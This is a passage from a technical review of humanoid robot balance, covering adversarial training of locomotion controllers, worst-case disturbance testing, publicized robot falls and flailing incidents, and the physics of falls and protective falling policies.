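|---|---|---|
| Pulling a cart | 300 kg | 200 kg |
| Carrying a payload in the hands | 12.25 kg | 12.25 kg |
| Carrying a small fridge against the chest | 7.0 kg | 6.0 kg |
| Carrying a canister at the side | 6.1 kg | 2.6 kg |

A failure here could be a fall, a dropped object or a protective motor stop, so the table doesn't give the load at which the robot falls. At fixed loads, HULK completed all four trials of each carrying task, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 47%. Dang and colleagues say they have not demonstrated picking up objects, changing grip or rapid contact changes.

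### A rail to hold on to

Contact can also prevent falls. In *iGPC*, a simulated G1 was pushed twice within reach of a rail. The expert policy had exact information from the simulator, while the student policy used only a depth camera, a laser scanner and proprioception. As before, a fall meant sustained ground contact by a knee, the pelvis, the torso or the head. Each entry covers 512 trials.

| Change in velocity per push | Legs only | Expert with rail | Student with rail |
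|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5–2.0 m/s | 2.34% | 0.59% | 0.98% |
| 2.0–2.5 m/s | 18.36% | 4.69% | 4.88% |
| 2.5–3.0 m/s | 40.43% | 22.66% | 17.19% |

The rail probably explains much of the difference, but the leg-only policy was also trained differently. Running iGPC without the rail would show how much the rail contributes. The simulator also gave the separate finger controller exact contact forces, even for the student. The real G1 grasped a rail after a push, but the paper gives no success rate, and none of the trials made the rail break or the hand slip.

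In the box-pushing test, the robot pushed a 3.8 kg cube for up to 60 seconds. The friction coefficient was 0.6, so sliding the cube took about 22 newtons. The student pushed it 67.6 m on average and the expert 66.1 m, compared with 45.2 m for a controller called VisualMimic. The student's cube drifted 13.8 m sideways, compared with 36.3 m for VisualMimic. Measurement stopped at the first fall, but the paper doesn't report how many falls occurred. The friction stayed constant, whereas a wet patch with a coefficient of 0.2 would suddenly cut the resistance to 7 newtons.

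### What a search for the worst load would look like

None of these tests searches for the worst load:

| Work | What the test varies | How the team chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| *HAFO* | Force and direction of pushes | Raises the force step by step |
| Shi, Liu and colleagues | Arm movements | Ranks clips for training, tests on a fixed collection |
| Lyu and colleagues | Trunk force, weight in one hand | Steps through preset values |
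| Dang and colleagues | Push force, carried weight | Steps through increasing values |
| Pudasaini and colleagues | Hand forces | Draws them at random |
| *iGPC* | Pushes near a rail | Samples within three ranges |

ALMI's ranking comes closest because it identifies the movements that the current leg controller handles worst. But it can only choose from recorded clips, and it is used for training.

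A search over sudden releases could start with every combination of five weights, nine grip points, 25 moments within a step and three kinds of release (left hand, right hand or both), which makes 3,375 cases. A simulator with 4,096 parallel robots could run these in one ten-second batch. Combining each case with the 1,000 pushes from the earlier example would take 824 batches, or about 2.3 hours of simulated time. A trained adversary becomes useful when the load can shift several times, or when the adversary can build up a force and then wait for the robot to lean into it.

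The disturbance budget needs a special rule for contact. Under the rate limit that the ETH team used for its attacks on ANYmal, a force takes at least 0.2 seconds to go from its maximum to zero, which is longer than the robot has after dropping the 5 kg box. The budget should let a hand force disappear instantly but limit how quickly it can build up, with a separate allowance for jams. It should also exclude loads that the arms cannot hold, since the robot would drop them before they made it fall.

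The tester can narrow the search further by using the capture point to choose which moments of release to simulate first. During an ordinary carrying run, the software can calculate at every policy step where the capture point would be if the hands let go at that instant. Ten seconds of walking give 500 possible moments of release, and the tester can start with the ones that put the capture point furthest from anywhere the foot can reach. This measure ignores the jerk of the unloaded arms, so the tester also needs to try some moments that look harmless by this measure.

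The worst cases should be easier to repeat on a real robot than a simulated force on a moving foot, because an electromagnet could hold a steel weight at the hand and drop it at a chosen moment in the stride.

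## What is gained by training the controller and the adversary against each other?

Engineers can search for the worst push or load and retrain the controller on the falls it causes. The retrained controller may have new weaknesses, so the adversary can keep searching while the controller learns. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) gave this method its name and standard form.

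### Two players and one reward

In their version, both players act on the same simulated robot. At every step, the controller $\pi$ chooses its action $a_t$ and the adversary $\nu$ chooses a disturbance $d_t$. The controller receives the reward $r$ and the adversary receives $-r$. The aim is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t,d_t)\Big].$$

The inner minimum is a search for the disturbances that give a fixed controller its lowest reward, and the outer maximum selects the controller for which that lowest reward is highest. If the adversary is the worst one possible within its limits, the controller earns at least this reward against any other adversary with the same limits. A trained adversary only approximates the worst one, so the reward in training can be higher than the true minimum.

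The algorithm trains the controller for some rounds against a fixed adversary, then the adversary against a fixed controller, and repeats. If the adversary never changed, the controller could learn to withstand little beyond the disturbances that adversary tends to apply. The force permitted to the adversary determines how pessimistic the training is. With zero force, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning, and with too much force, no controller can do the task.

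Pinto and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks: a pole on a cart, a swimmer, a one-legged hopper, and two runners that move in a vertical plane. They trained 50 controllers per task from different random starting weights. When tested without disturbances, the best jointly trained controllers earned 7% and 8% more reward than the best ordinary ones on the two runners, and about the same on the other tasks.

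The researchers then froze the controllers and trained a new adversary against each one. The jointly trained controllers kept more of their reward than the others. They also coped better with changes to the robot's mass or the floor's friction, although training had included neither change. The researchers had expected this because an error in the simulated physics acts much like an extra force. Higher friction, for example, is similar to a force opposing the robot's motion.

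The ordinary controllers had trained without disturbances, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain would have come from training with random pushes. The team also measured reward instead of falls and didn't test a real robot.

### A limit on the loss per newton

The idea of treating disturbances as an opponent comes from H-infinity control, a branch of control theory. It limits how much error a disturbance can cause relative to its size:

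$$\sup_{w\neq 0}\frac{\|z\|_2}{\|w\|_2} < \eta$$

Here $w$ is the disturbance over the whole run, $z$ is the resulting error, and $\eta$ is the limit. The supremum (the largest value the ratio reaches or approaches) is taken over every possible disturbance.

In *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control* (2024), Long, Yu and colleagues turn this limit into a training constraint for four-legged robots. They define the cost $C_t$ as the gap between the highest possible task reward and the actual one. The adversary chooses a force $d_t$ on the trunk to maximize $C_t - \eta\|d_t\|_2$, so it pays for every newton. The controller maximizes its usual reward under the condition

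$$\mathbb{E}\big[\eta\|d_t\|_2 - C_t + V(s_t) - V(s_{t+1})\big] > 0,$$

where $V(s)$ is the expected future cost from state $s$. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.01 per newton. A 50-newton force may then cost the controller 0.5 points per step on average. The last two terms make the condition less strict while the robot is recovering, because the future cost falls from one step to the next. Over a long run these terms cancel except for the first and last, so they do not loosen the long-term limit. When the controller violates the condition, the training algorithm gives it more weight.

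The accompanying proof is weaker than the classical guarantee. It requires the condition to hold in every state the robot reaches, while training enforces only an average over samples. It also covers only one adversary's forces, whereas the H-infinity limit covers all disturbances. In addition, $\eta$ changes during training. After each round, the software moves it a tenth of the way towards the latest measured ratio of cost to force, so a controller that gets worse also gets a looser limit.

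To separate the effects of the adversary and the constraint, the team trained four controllers for the Unitree Aliengo: one with both, one with only the adversary, one with only the constraint, and one with neither. For the two without a learned adversary, the team used random forces that increased from 0 to 100 newtons during training. The controller with an adversary but no constraint failed immediately in the tests, even under random forces. The controller with both followed speed commands about as well as the two trained with random forces on slopes, and better on stairs and uneven blocks.

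Long and colleagues then froze all four controllers and trained a new adversary from scratch against each. Three controllers failed at the first attack, while the one trained with both the adversary and the constraint withstood many. This is good evidence that the improvement extends beyond the opponent used in training. But the new adversaries trained for only 500 rounds, compared with 5,000 for the controllers, and they were trained by the same procedure as the adversary that the successful controller had already faced. A different reward for the adversary might have exposed another weakness.

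The team also trained a robot to walk on its hind legs. In simulation, they hit it with a force of 100 to 150 newtons for 0.2 seconds, an impulse of 20 to 30 newton-seconds. The robot fell much less often with the jointly trained controller than with the randomly trained one. The project's hardware demonstrations include hits by 3 and 5 kg balls, shoves by an adult and a floor covered in grease, but no success rates.

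### SA2RT on a humanoid

Zhang, Cao and colleagues brought joint training to the Unitree G1 with a method they call SA2RT, short for "selective adversarial attack for robust training". Their adversary disturbs what the policy senses and what the motors do, and it also decides when to attack:

$$a_t = \pi(s_t + b_t\,\delta_{s,t}) + b_t\,\delta_{a,t}, \qquad \max\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \hat R_t\Big] - \lambda\sum_t b_t$$

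The switch $b_t$ is 1 when the adversary attacks and 0 when it does not. $\delta_s$ is the error in the readings, $\delta_a$ is the error in the action, $\hat R_t$ is the adversary's reward, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each attacked step.

The permitted errors are small. For walking, the adversary can alter each joint angle by 0.9 degrees, each joint speed by 0.5 radians per second and the measured direction of gravity by about 3 degrees per axis. It can also scale the height map by up to 20%, shift it by 2.5 centimetres and change motor torques by 5%. With the published weights, the adversary gains 1 point for a fall and loses 0.1 for each step it attacks, so a fall alone is enough to offset ten attacked steps, or 0.2 seconds.

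The controller and the adversary have separate rewards, so the game is not zero-sum. Zhang and colleagues argue that an adversary in a zero-sum game may stop improving, which leaves the controller adapted to weak attacks. The ETH experiments on ANYmal support a separate reward for a different reason, because an adversary rewarded for lowering the controller's reward never learned to cause falls. However, an adversary with a separate reward doesn't search directly for the controller's lowest reward, so even a perfect adversary would give no lower bound on that reward. This is a reasonable trade-off for a team that mainly wants to prevent falls.

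Training starts from a controller that can already walk or follow motions. The adversary and the controller then alternate, each training for 100 rounds at a time, with the adversary going first. The table gives success rates in simulation, where the random and learned disturbances have the same limits.

| How the controller trained | Under random disturbances | Under the learned adversary |
|---|---|---|
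| Without disturbances | 77.3% | 0% |
| Domain randomization | 94.4% | 0% |
| SA2RT | 97.4% | 95.7% |

The added robustness did not make the robot less accurate. In simulation without disturbances, the average error in walking speed was 0.19 metres per second with SA2RT, compared with 0.25 with domain randomization.

In a 120-second dance on the real G1, the controller trained with domain randomization drifted further and further from the reference motion and lost its balance after 65 seconds. The SA2RT controller finished the dance, with a 32% lower tracking error. The paper reports no repeated runs, so part of the difference between 65 and 120 seconds could be chance.

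The robot also crossed five kinds of terrain. With SA2RT, its success rate rose from 73% to 90% on sand and reached 84% on stairs and 95% on grass. The team describes 50 trials per terrain, so every rate should be a multiple of 2%. Since 73% and 95% are not, the team must have counted or averaged the trials in a way the paper does not explain.

### Who attacked the finished controller?

The 95.7% figure would be most informative if Zhang and colleagues had frozen the finished controller and trained a new adversary against it. The published paper and its appendix don't describe this step and report only that the team applied the learned adversary to the controllers.

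If the test reused the adversary from training, the controller had just trained against it for its final 100 rounds. A success rate of 95.7% would then show that the controller learned to withstand known attacks, but not how many attacks within the same limits would still make it fall. Uesato and colleagues' humanoid and the retrained simple controller in the ETH study still had weaknesses that the old attacks did not reveal.

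The 0% results are less affected by this problem, because an attack that topples a controller every time exposes a real weakness, whichever controller the adversary trained on. But the gap between 0% and 95.7% may exaggerate the benefit of joint training, since an adversary that is strong against two controllers can be out of date against the third. The team could settle this by training several new adversaries against the frozen SA2RT controller, with different starting weights and rewards. Even a good result would cover only sensor and motor errors.

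### How joint training goes wrong

The controller learns nothing from an adversary that is too strong. If every version of the controller falls within half a second, they all earn about the same reward, and the training algorithm cannot identify which changes helped. Long and colleagues saw training collapse even with random forces when these could reach 100 newtons from the start. Raising the limit gradually solved the problem. Collapse is harder to avoid with a learned adversary because the adversary can improve faster than the controller.

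When the adversary is too weak, the failure is harder to notice. The controller's reward rises and training looks successful, but this may only be because the adversary is stuck on one poor attack.

The controller and the adversary can also cycle through the same strategies. Suppose a controller that braces against leftward pushes survives 90% of them but only 30% of rightward pushes, and the reverse holds if it braces against rightward pushes. A wider stance survives 55% of both. While the adversary pushes left, the controller does best by bracing against leftward pushes. The adversary then switches to pushing right, the controller adapts, and the adversary switches back. Each time the controller retrains, it survives 90% of the current pushes, but this falls to 30% when the adversary next switches. It never adopts the wider stance, which has a worst case of 55% rather than 30%.

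Finally, a controller can become too cautious. If attacks are always possible, it may learn to take short steps in a low crouch even when the robot should be walking briskly. Zhang and colleagues trained a second adversary that attacked at every step. As they raised the permitted errors, controllers trained against it lost more performance in undisturbed walking than those trained against the selective adversary, and eventually did worse than the controller trained with domain randomization. When the penalty for attacking, $\lambda$, was low, the selective adversary wasted attacks on stable moments, and when it was very high, the adversary attacked too rarely for the controller to learn much.

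*HWC-Loco* (Lin, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) also treats humanoid walking as a robust optimization problem. To limit caution, it uses a two-level controller that switches between pursuing the task and recovering balance as the situation requires.

### Several adversaries at once

Dong and colleagues address weak adversaries and excessive caution with a method called ROLAH, which trains a whole herd of $m$ adversaries. In each round, it tests the controller against all of them, selects the $k$ most harmful and trains only those. The controller then maximizes its average reward against the worst $k$:

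$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu_1,\dots,\nu_m}\ \frac1k\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{worst }k} R(\pi,\nu_i)$$

With $k=1$, the aim is the same as with a single adversary and the exact solutions are provably identical, so any benefit comes from a better search. Larger values of $k$ keep one extreme and unlikely attack from dominating training.

In the bracing example, a herd with one adversary on each side stops the cycling if $k=1$. Only the worse opponent counts then, and the wide stance wins with 55% to the braced controller's 30%. With $k=2$, the braced controller wins because it averages 60% across both opponents, despite its weak side. A larger $k$ therefore reduces caution partly by leaving some weaknesses in place, and a tester needs to know $k$ to interpret the result.

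Dong and colleagues report that their method produced more robust controllers than earlier methods did on standard simulated control tasks. These tasks are far simpler than controlling a complete humanoid with noisy sensors. Using a herd of adversaries also multiplies the computation, because every round needs simulated runs against each one.

### Rewarding harm relative to effort

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, instead try to keep one adversary from becoming too strong. Their method, CoDRA, short for "cost-to-disturbance ratio adversarial training", uses the ratio

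$$J=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t\gamma^t\|d_t\|_2^2\big]},$$

where $c_t$ is the controller's cost and $\gamma$ discounts later steps. The controller minimizes $J$ and the adversary maximizes it. If the adversary makes every force 10% larger, the denominator grows by 21%, so the change pays only if the cost grows by more than that. The method needs no separate price for disturbances, unlike SA2RT.

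An adversary can make the ratio, as defined, arbitrarily large by hardly pushing, because balancing has some cost even without a push. In the software, Lee and Lee add 1 to the estimated size of each sum, which in effect keeps the ratio finite. They also state that the method gives no formal H-infinity guarantee.

The CoDRA experiments used two simulated pendulums mounted on carts, with 20 training runs per method. When a constant sideways force of 4 units was applied to the harder one, which has two linked poles, the CoDRA controller let the poles fall in 8% of trials, while the five main competitors did so in 54% to 100%. At 6 units, more than the adversary could apply in training, CoDRA failed in 78% of trials and the competitors in 87% to 100%.

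On the single pendulum, CoDRA had no such advantage. Under the largest force, both the original method of Pinto and colleagues and training without disturbances had lower average costs than CoDRA, though the differences could be due to chance. When the researchers changed the masses, domain randomization had the best worst-case result. These tests used preset forces and masses, so they don't show how the controllers would perform against a new adversary.

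### The case for better random disturbances

Domain randomization optimizes average performance, which is what matters to many operators. Suppose a robot with controller A falls after 0.1% of ordinary pushes and always falls under one rare sequence of pushes. With controller B, it withstands that sequence but falls after 0.3% of ordinary pushes. B is better only if the rare sequence accounts for more than about 0.2% of all disturbances. An operator who expects deliberate attacks has reason to prefer B, but in a fenced warehouse the robot may fall less often with A.

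SA2RT spends half its training rounds on the adversary, so a controller trained with random disturbances could practise for twice as long in the same number of rounds. Other changes can also improve balance without an adversary. *HANDOFF* improved it with balance rewards and practice in getting up. *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* trained a four-legged robot with increasingly difficult pushes from six directions. When the team removed individual abilities from the controller during training, they found that the choice of footholds contributed most to survival.

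Several comparisons also use a weak form of randomization. Lee and Lee tested their controllers with a constant force, but they trained the random-force controller with a new force at every step, and such forces largely cancel out. Their domain randomization varied only the masses. In the SA2RT study, the random errors had the same size limits as the learned ones, but the paper doesn't give their duration, and brief errors largely average out. Well-tuned randomization would include lasting errors, sudden releases and combinations of faults, and would raise their strength as the controller improved.

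The argument for training an adversary is that even good random training rarely produces harmful sequences of disturbances that depend on a particular order. Long and colleagues provide the fairest test of this, because their random forces became stronger during training and each frozen controller faced its own new adversary. The randomly trained controller still failed at the first attack. The test applied forces to the trunk of a simulated four-legged robot. No study discussed here repeats the comparison with pushes on a humanoid. That includes ALMI, whose opponents are the robot's own legs and arms.

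Training can also combine random disturbances with learned attacks. When the ETH team retrained ANYmal's competition controller, learned attacks only occasionally replaced the random disturbances. For a team that already has a good randomized controller, this is a less demanding first experiment than a full game between two networks, and most of the training still uses disturbances that the robot is likely to meet.

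## What do public falls and flailing episodes show that tests had missed?

Nearly all experiments with learned adversaries begin with a robot standing or walking on its own. But several public incidents in 2025 and 2026 began with the robot on a crane, on a tether, or on the floor after a fall. The evidence for most of these incidents is a short video and a sentence or two from the maker or operator, so the cause remains uncertain.

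### Robots on cranes and tethers

In July 2025, a humanoid hanging from a crane flailed until the crane fell over. The robot belonged to REK, an American company that stages robot fights. REK's Cix Liv blamed human error, telling viewers in a quote carried by Futurism: "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground." He gave the journalist Ashlee Vance the same cause, according to another Futurism article. His explanation is the most precise that any operator gave in these cases, but he had also asked viewers to make the clip go viral so that he could pay for repairs. Ngo (2025) reported in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* that nobody had independently verified the clip. Reports also disagree on whether the robot was a Unitree G1 or an H1.

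The PD formula makes Liv's explanation plausible. To produce 60 newton-metres at a knee with a stiffness of 300 newton-metres per radian, for example, the policy has to set a target angle 0.2 radian (11 degrees) beyond the current one. On the ground, the robot's weight keeps the knee from reaching that angle, but in the air the leg swings the full 11 degrees without pushing the trunk upright. The next reading still shows a tilted trunk, so the policy outputs another large correction, up to 50 times a second.

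An episode filmed in May 2025 looks similar but may have a different cause. The video shows what seems to be an H1, attached by its head to a stand, flailing close to two workers. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* traces the usual explanation to a YouTube channel, which suggested that the tether upset the robot's balance and the controller overreacted. Unitree had not replied to New Atlas. Heise's *Malfunction* considers a code error more likely. The robot walked forward as it flailed, according to TechSpot, and stopped moving once a worker had hoisted it, according to Boing Boing (2025). Its feet must have touched the ground for part of the episode. This does not fit Liv's explanation, although someone may have switched the robot off just as it left the floor.

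A tether can unbalance a robot that still has its feet on the ground. If a cable slants by 10 degrees and bears half the weight of a 47 kg robot, the mass New Atlas gives for the H1, it pulls the head forwards with 40 newtons. At a height of 1.8 m, that force produces a tipping moment of 72 newton-metres. With half the weight on the feet, a sole that extends 10 cm forward from its middle can counter only 23 newton-metres.

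### A fall beside a person

In a clip shared in February 2026, a Unitree G1 loses its balance while performing for a crowd in China. A man who appears to be its operator tries to grab it. As it hits the ground, its limbs thrash in all directions and bloody his nose. In *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose*, Landymore cites an explanation from Eren Chen, who claims to work for a competitor, Booster Robotics. Chen blames training that rewards the robot for standing up by any means. Landymore quotes no statement from Unitree and adds that G1s in other videos often, but not always, thrash after a fall.

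Chen's account assumes that a get-up routine was running. A tracking controller with no such routine could also make the robot thrash, because it keeps producing joint targets for a dance or a kick while the robot lies on its back. The video does not show which kind of controller the G1 was using. A get-up routine would need gentler training, while a tracking controller would need some reliable response to a fall.

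### Falls on stage

The Russian humanoid AIdol walked slowly onto a Moscow stage with two men in November 2025. It fell on its face as it raised its hand to wave, and Russian Life's *A Russian AIDOL Falls* (2025) reports that it seemed to convulse on the floor. The hall was dark, and the company's founder, Vladimir Vitukhin, blamed stereo cameras that are sensitive to lighting, Meduza (2025) reports. He also said the team had tested the robot under various conditions, according to Euronews' *Russia’s first AI-powered humanoid robot AIDOL collapses during its onstage debut* (2025).

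The camera explanation works only if AIdol used camera images to balance, and a controller running on proprioception does not need them. Waving may also have caused the fall. *China's Xpeng humanoid robot faceplants during public debut* (Ngo, 2026) reports that Iron, a humanoid made by the Chinese carmaker Xpeng, also fell as it lifted an arm on stage in January 2026. But both robots had just walked to their places, so stopping or turning could equally have caused the falls.

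At a Tesla event in Miami in December 2025, an Optimus robot knocked over some water bottles, raised both hands towards its head and fell backwards. The gesture looked like a person taking off a headset, so many viewers concluded that a remote operator had disconnected. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough*, treats this as speculation, though people had apparently controlled some Optimus robots at an earlier event. Tesla did not answer requests for comment from Fortune or Popular Science (*2025 proved humanoid robots are here to stay. And fall down*, 2025).

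Even if the headset theory is right, it explains the gesture better than the fall. If a 35 kg robot moves its arms, weighing 5 kg together, back by 20 cm, its centre of mass shifts by only 2.9 cm. A controller that was still balancing the legs should handle that unless the arms moved very fast. The legs may have stopped responding when the connection ended, but only Tesla's logs could confirm this.

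### Start lines, barriers and spectators

The Beijing half-marathon of April 2025 is unusual because reporters counted both the robots that failed and those that did not. Fortune's *China's first robot marathon runners trip, emit smoke, fall apart* (2025) reports that four of the 21 starters finished within the time limit, while Semafor's *Robots compete in Beijing half marathon* (2025) counts six finishers. The winner fell once in 2 hours and 40 minutes, which is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from two falls an hour to one in 100 hours.

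A G1 collapsed at the start of a race. Unitree said that a third-party team had mishandled it (TechNode, 2025). A tester can learn little from this explanation, because mishandling could mean a wrong setting, a bad starting pose or a hand on the robot as the policy took over. Another robot hit a railing and brought down its operator (Euronews, 2025). A year later, the winning robot ran faster than the human record holder, yet one robot again fell flat at the start line and another bumped into a barrier (WYSU, 2026).

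In February 2025, a Unitree humanoid at a Chinese festival lurched towards spectators behind a barricade, and security staff pulled it back. NDTV's *AI Robot Attacks Crowd At China Festival* (2025) places the incident in Tianjin, Popular Science places it in Guangdong, and New Atlas could not verify the clip. According to Popular Science, the robot probably tripped over part of the barrier and flailed forwards to regain its balance. If so, most push tests would count this as a success, because the robot did not fall. If a robot pitches forwards at 1.5 metres per second with its centre of mass at 0.7 m, its capture point, where it must step to come to rest, is 40 cm ahead. If a spectator is standing there, the step that would restore its balance would hit them. In Chengdu in February 2026, a humanoid collided with an elderly spectator and both fell, according to Asia Business Daily's *Falling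 and Colliding*.

A robot can injure someone without losing its balance. OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026), which has a machine-written summary, describes a Unitree robot that kicked a five-year-old in the face during a martial-arts routine. A search for falls would miss this incident because the robot was apparently carrying out its commanded movement.

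### Why simulators seldom reach these states

Training usually ends an episode when the robot falls, then starts the next one with the robot back on its feet. Rudin and colleagues, for instance, end the episode as soon as the trunk touches the ground. Otherwise, if an untrained robot fell one second into a 20-second episode, 95% of the data would show it on the floor, where it learns little about walking.

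The cost appears in the rule by which reinforcement learning adjusts the policy's weights $\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta J \ \propto\ \sum_s d^\pi(s)\sum_a Q^\pi(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\,\pi(a\mid s)$$

Here $J$ is the expected total reward, $d^\pi(s)$ is how often the robot visits state $s$ in training, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected reward after taking action $a$ in that state. For a robot on its back or hanging from a crane, $d^\pi(s)$ is zero, so no training step corrects what the policy does there. The network still outputs 29 joint targets, which are a by-product of what it learned for standing and walking.

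Adversaries also miss what happens after a fall. The attack network of Shi and colleagues loses a point for every step the robot survives, so its task ends when the robot falls. Its reward doesn't distinguish a fall that ends in thrashing from one that ends with the robot lying still.

### Training from the floor

*StableMimic* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts half of all training episodes with a G1 lying down or partly up. These starting states come from recordings of people getting up and are varied slightly, for example by up to 0.1 radian in each joint. While the robot gets up, it gets no reward for following the dance command, only for how closely its next posture matches the next frame of the recording, which the policy never receives. One network specializes in tracking and another in recovery. A third blends their outputs using only the robot's recent body measurements, so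 the robot needs no separate signal that it has fallen.

The team then pushed simulated G1s with 525 to 575 newtons for 0.2 seconds. That is an impulse of 105 to 115 newton-seconds, roughly what a running person delivers. Each controller received the same 100 pushes. The table covers the three seconds after each fall starts. Its speeds and torques are values that the robot exceeded only 5% of the time.

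| Controller | Recovered | Limb speed (m/s) | Limb travel (m) | Joint torque (N·m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeyondMimic-style tracker | 0 of 100 | 8.6 | 39.0 | 63.7 |
| BFM-Zero | 94 of 100 | 5.5 | 18.4 | 31.9 |
| KungFuAthlete | 100 of 100 | 5.5 | 16.2 | 37.4 |
| StableMimic, single network | 98 of 100 | 6.1 | 16.0 | 27.9 |
| StableMimic | 100 of 100 | 4.9 | 13.8 | 19.6 |

The tracker thrashed the most, moving its limbs more than twice as far as any of the others, even though nobody had trained it to stand up. This counts against Chen's explanation as a general rule. The test also held the command still for controllers that follow poses, presumably including this one, so a fixed pose seems to be enough to cause thrashing. The G1 in the video could still have been running a rough get-up routine.

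The comparison does not isolate the effect of starting on the floor, because the controllers differ in many other ways and both versions of StableMimic trained with such starts. The ablation by Cheng and colleagues also supports training with fallen starts, though it removed a second feature along with them. Wu and colleagues also omit the simplest alternative, which is to set the stiffness $K_p$ to zero when the robot falls. The motors then only resist motion, with $\tau = -K_d\,\dot q$, so the limbs cannot thrash, but the robot stays down.

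StableMimic's limbs still reached almost 5 metres per second. Part of that speed comes from the fall, since the measurement starts while the body is still dropping. On average, the robot ended up 1.3 metres from where it fell, and it cannot detect a person within that distance. The simulated tests had no sensor noise or delay. The team showed a real G1 getting up and resuming its dance but gave no success rate. Wu and colleagues make no claims about states far from their get-up recordings, which would include a robot on a crane or held by a person.

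### Turning the incidents into tests

A tester doesn't need to know the true cause of an incident to test the condition it suggests.

| Incident | Test condition | Closest published work |
|---|---|---|
| REK robot on a crane | Switch the policy on with the feet in the air, then lower the robot | None among the studies above |
| H1 on a tether | Let a cable bear part of the weight at different angles | *HAFO* trains with a randomly varied pulling spring |
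| G1 and the operator's nose | Keep simulating after the fall, with a dummy within reach | Wu and colleagues measure limb motion, without a person |
| Optimus in Miami | Cut the operator's connection at any moment | None among the studies above |
| AIdol in Moscow | Combine damaged images with an arm gesture | *CAP* and *PROOF* use preset image faults |
| G1 at the start line | Let a person hold the robot while the policy takes over | None among the studies above |
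| Festival lurch | Catch a foot on a low bar and record how far the robot lunges | Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues penalize stumbling |

Only the stumble is part of an actual search for harmful conditions, and that search does not record who might be in the way. Uesato and colleagues did search over starting poses, so the same method could include hanging and lying starts. For thrashing, the adversary needs a new goal:

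$$\max_{d\in B}\ \ \max_{t_f\,\le\,t\,\le\,t_f+3\,\text{s}}\ \ \max_i\ |v_i(t)|$$

The fall begins at time $t_f$, and $v_i$ is the velocity of limb $i$. This search looks for the push after which an arm or leg moves fastest, and it needs a simulator that keeps running after the fall.

The disconnection test takes little compute. When the commands stop, the software can hold the last pose, move to a standing pose or cut the torque. The connection could fail at any of 500 moments in ten seconds of operation, so testing all three responses at each moment requires 1,500 cases, which fit into one batch of 4,096 simulated robots.

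### What the videos cannot settle

Viral clips are a skewed sample. Heise points out that malfunctions during development normally stay out of public view. The most spectacular failures spread furthest. For example, *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes a robot that hit a wall in training and threw sparks after landing on its back. Uneventful runs attract less attention. AIdol stayed upright in a second demonstration, with a little help, according to BGR's *Russia's First AI-Powered Robot Faceplanted During Its Public Reveal*. Selective clips can also make robots look more reliable than they are. Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) warns that impressive clips do not prove reliable, repeatable performance.

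Editing can also hide the cause of an incident, because a clip that begins with the flailing omits the command or shove that came before it. There is also no count of the hours robots ran without an incident. Unitree (2026) says it shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025. If 5,500 robots each ran for 10 hours, they would total 55,000 hours, and if each ran for 1,000 hours, they would total 5.5 million. The failure rate calculated from the same clips would differ by a factor of 100 between these two cases, even if somebody had filmed every incident.

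## What does the fall of a heavy humanoid do to the machine and to people?

In most of the searches described so far, the test ends when the robot falls, but the next half-second matters more to the robot's owner and anyone standing nearby. The damage depends on how much energy the fall releases, which part of the robot lands first and whether somebody is underneath.

### The energy of a fall

Suppose the robot is a rigid, uniform rod of mass $m$ and length $L$ that tips over its feet without sliding. Its centre of mass drops by half its length, which releases the energy

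$$E = \tfrac12\,m g L.$$

All of this becomes rotation about the feet. A rod whose top moves at speed $v$ has the energy $\tfrac16 m v^2$, so the head lands at

$$v = \sqrt{3gL}.$$

| Robot | Energy released | Head speed at landing |
|---|---|---|
| 70 kg, 1.7 m | 584 J | 7.1 m/s |
| 35 kg, 1.3 m | 223 J | 6.2 m/s |

The heavier robot releases 2.6 times as much energy, but its head lands only 14% faster because mass cancels out of the equation for speed. The heavier robot is close to the average size for current humanoids. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) gives a mean weight of 66 kg and a mean height of 163 cm.

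Unlike the rod, a real robot can bend. If the 70 kg robot squats until its centre of mass is 0.5 m above the floor, only 343 J remain for the fall, because the leg motors have absorbed the other 240 J. A step also absorbs energy when the foot strikes the floor. But motors can also add energy to the fall, and a hip that pushes with 100 newton-metres through one radian adds 100 J. A robot that was shoved or running also lands faster than the rod.

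### Learning to fall

*SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained two networks for the Unitree G1. A predictor monitors the trunk and joints for signs that a fall has become unavoidable, and a protective policy then takes over from the walking controller. To collect falls, the team disturbed the walking controller in 81,920 simulated runs with pushes, slips, obstacles, delays, sensor errors and altered physics, up to three at a time.

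The protective policy loses reward for every contact force, multiplied by a weight for the part that is hit. The weight is 1,000 for the head and hands, 1 for the shins and shoulders, and 0.5 for the torso, thighs and elbows. Further penalties apply when a joint carries more load than its specification allows. The team then compared four responses in over 5,000 simulated falls:

| Response to the fall | Mean peak contact force | Mean peak joint torque | Contact on head or hands |
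|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running the walking controller | 4,036 N | 613 N·m | 99% |
| Hold a standing pose | 3,132 N | 402 N·m | 82% |
| Let the motors only resist motion | 3,138 N | 304 N·m | 56% |
| SafeFall | 1,279 N | 132 N·m | 0.7% |

The reported 68.3% cut in contact force compares SafeFall with a controller that keeps trying to walk. The cut is 59% compared with an easy alternative, which is to program the motors to resist motion. The force under SafeFall also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1,008 newtons, so some falls were still hard.

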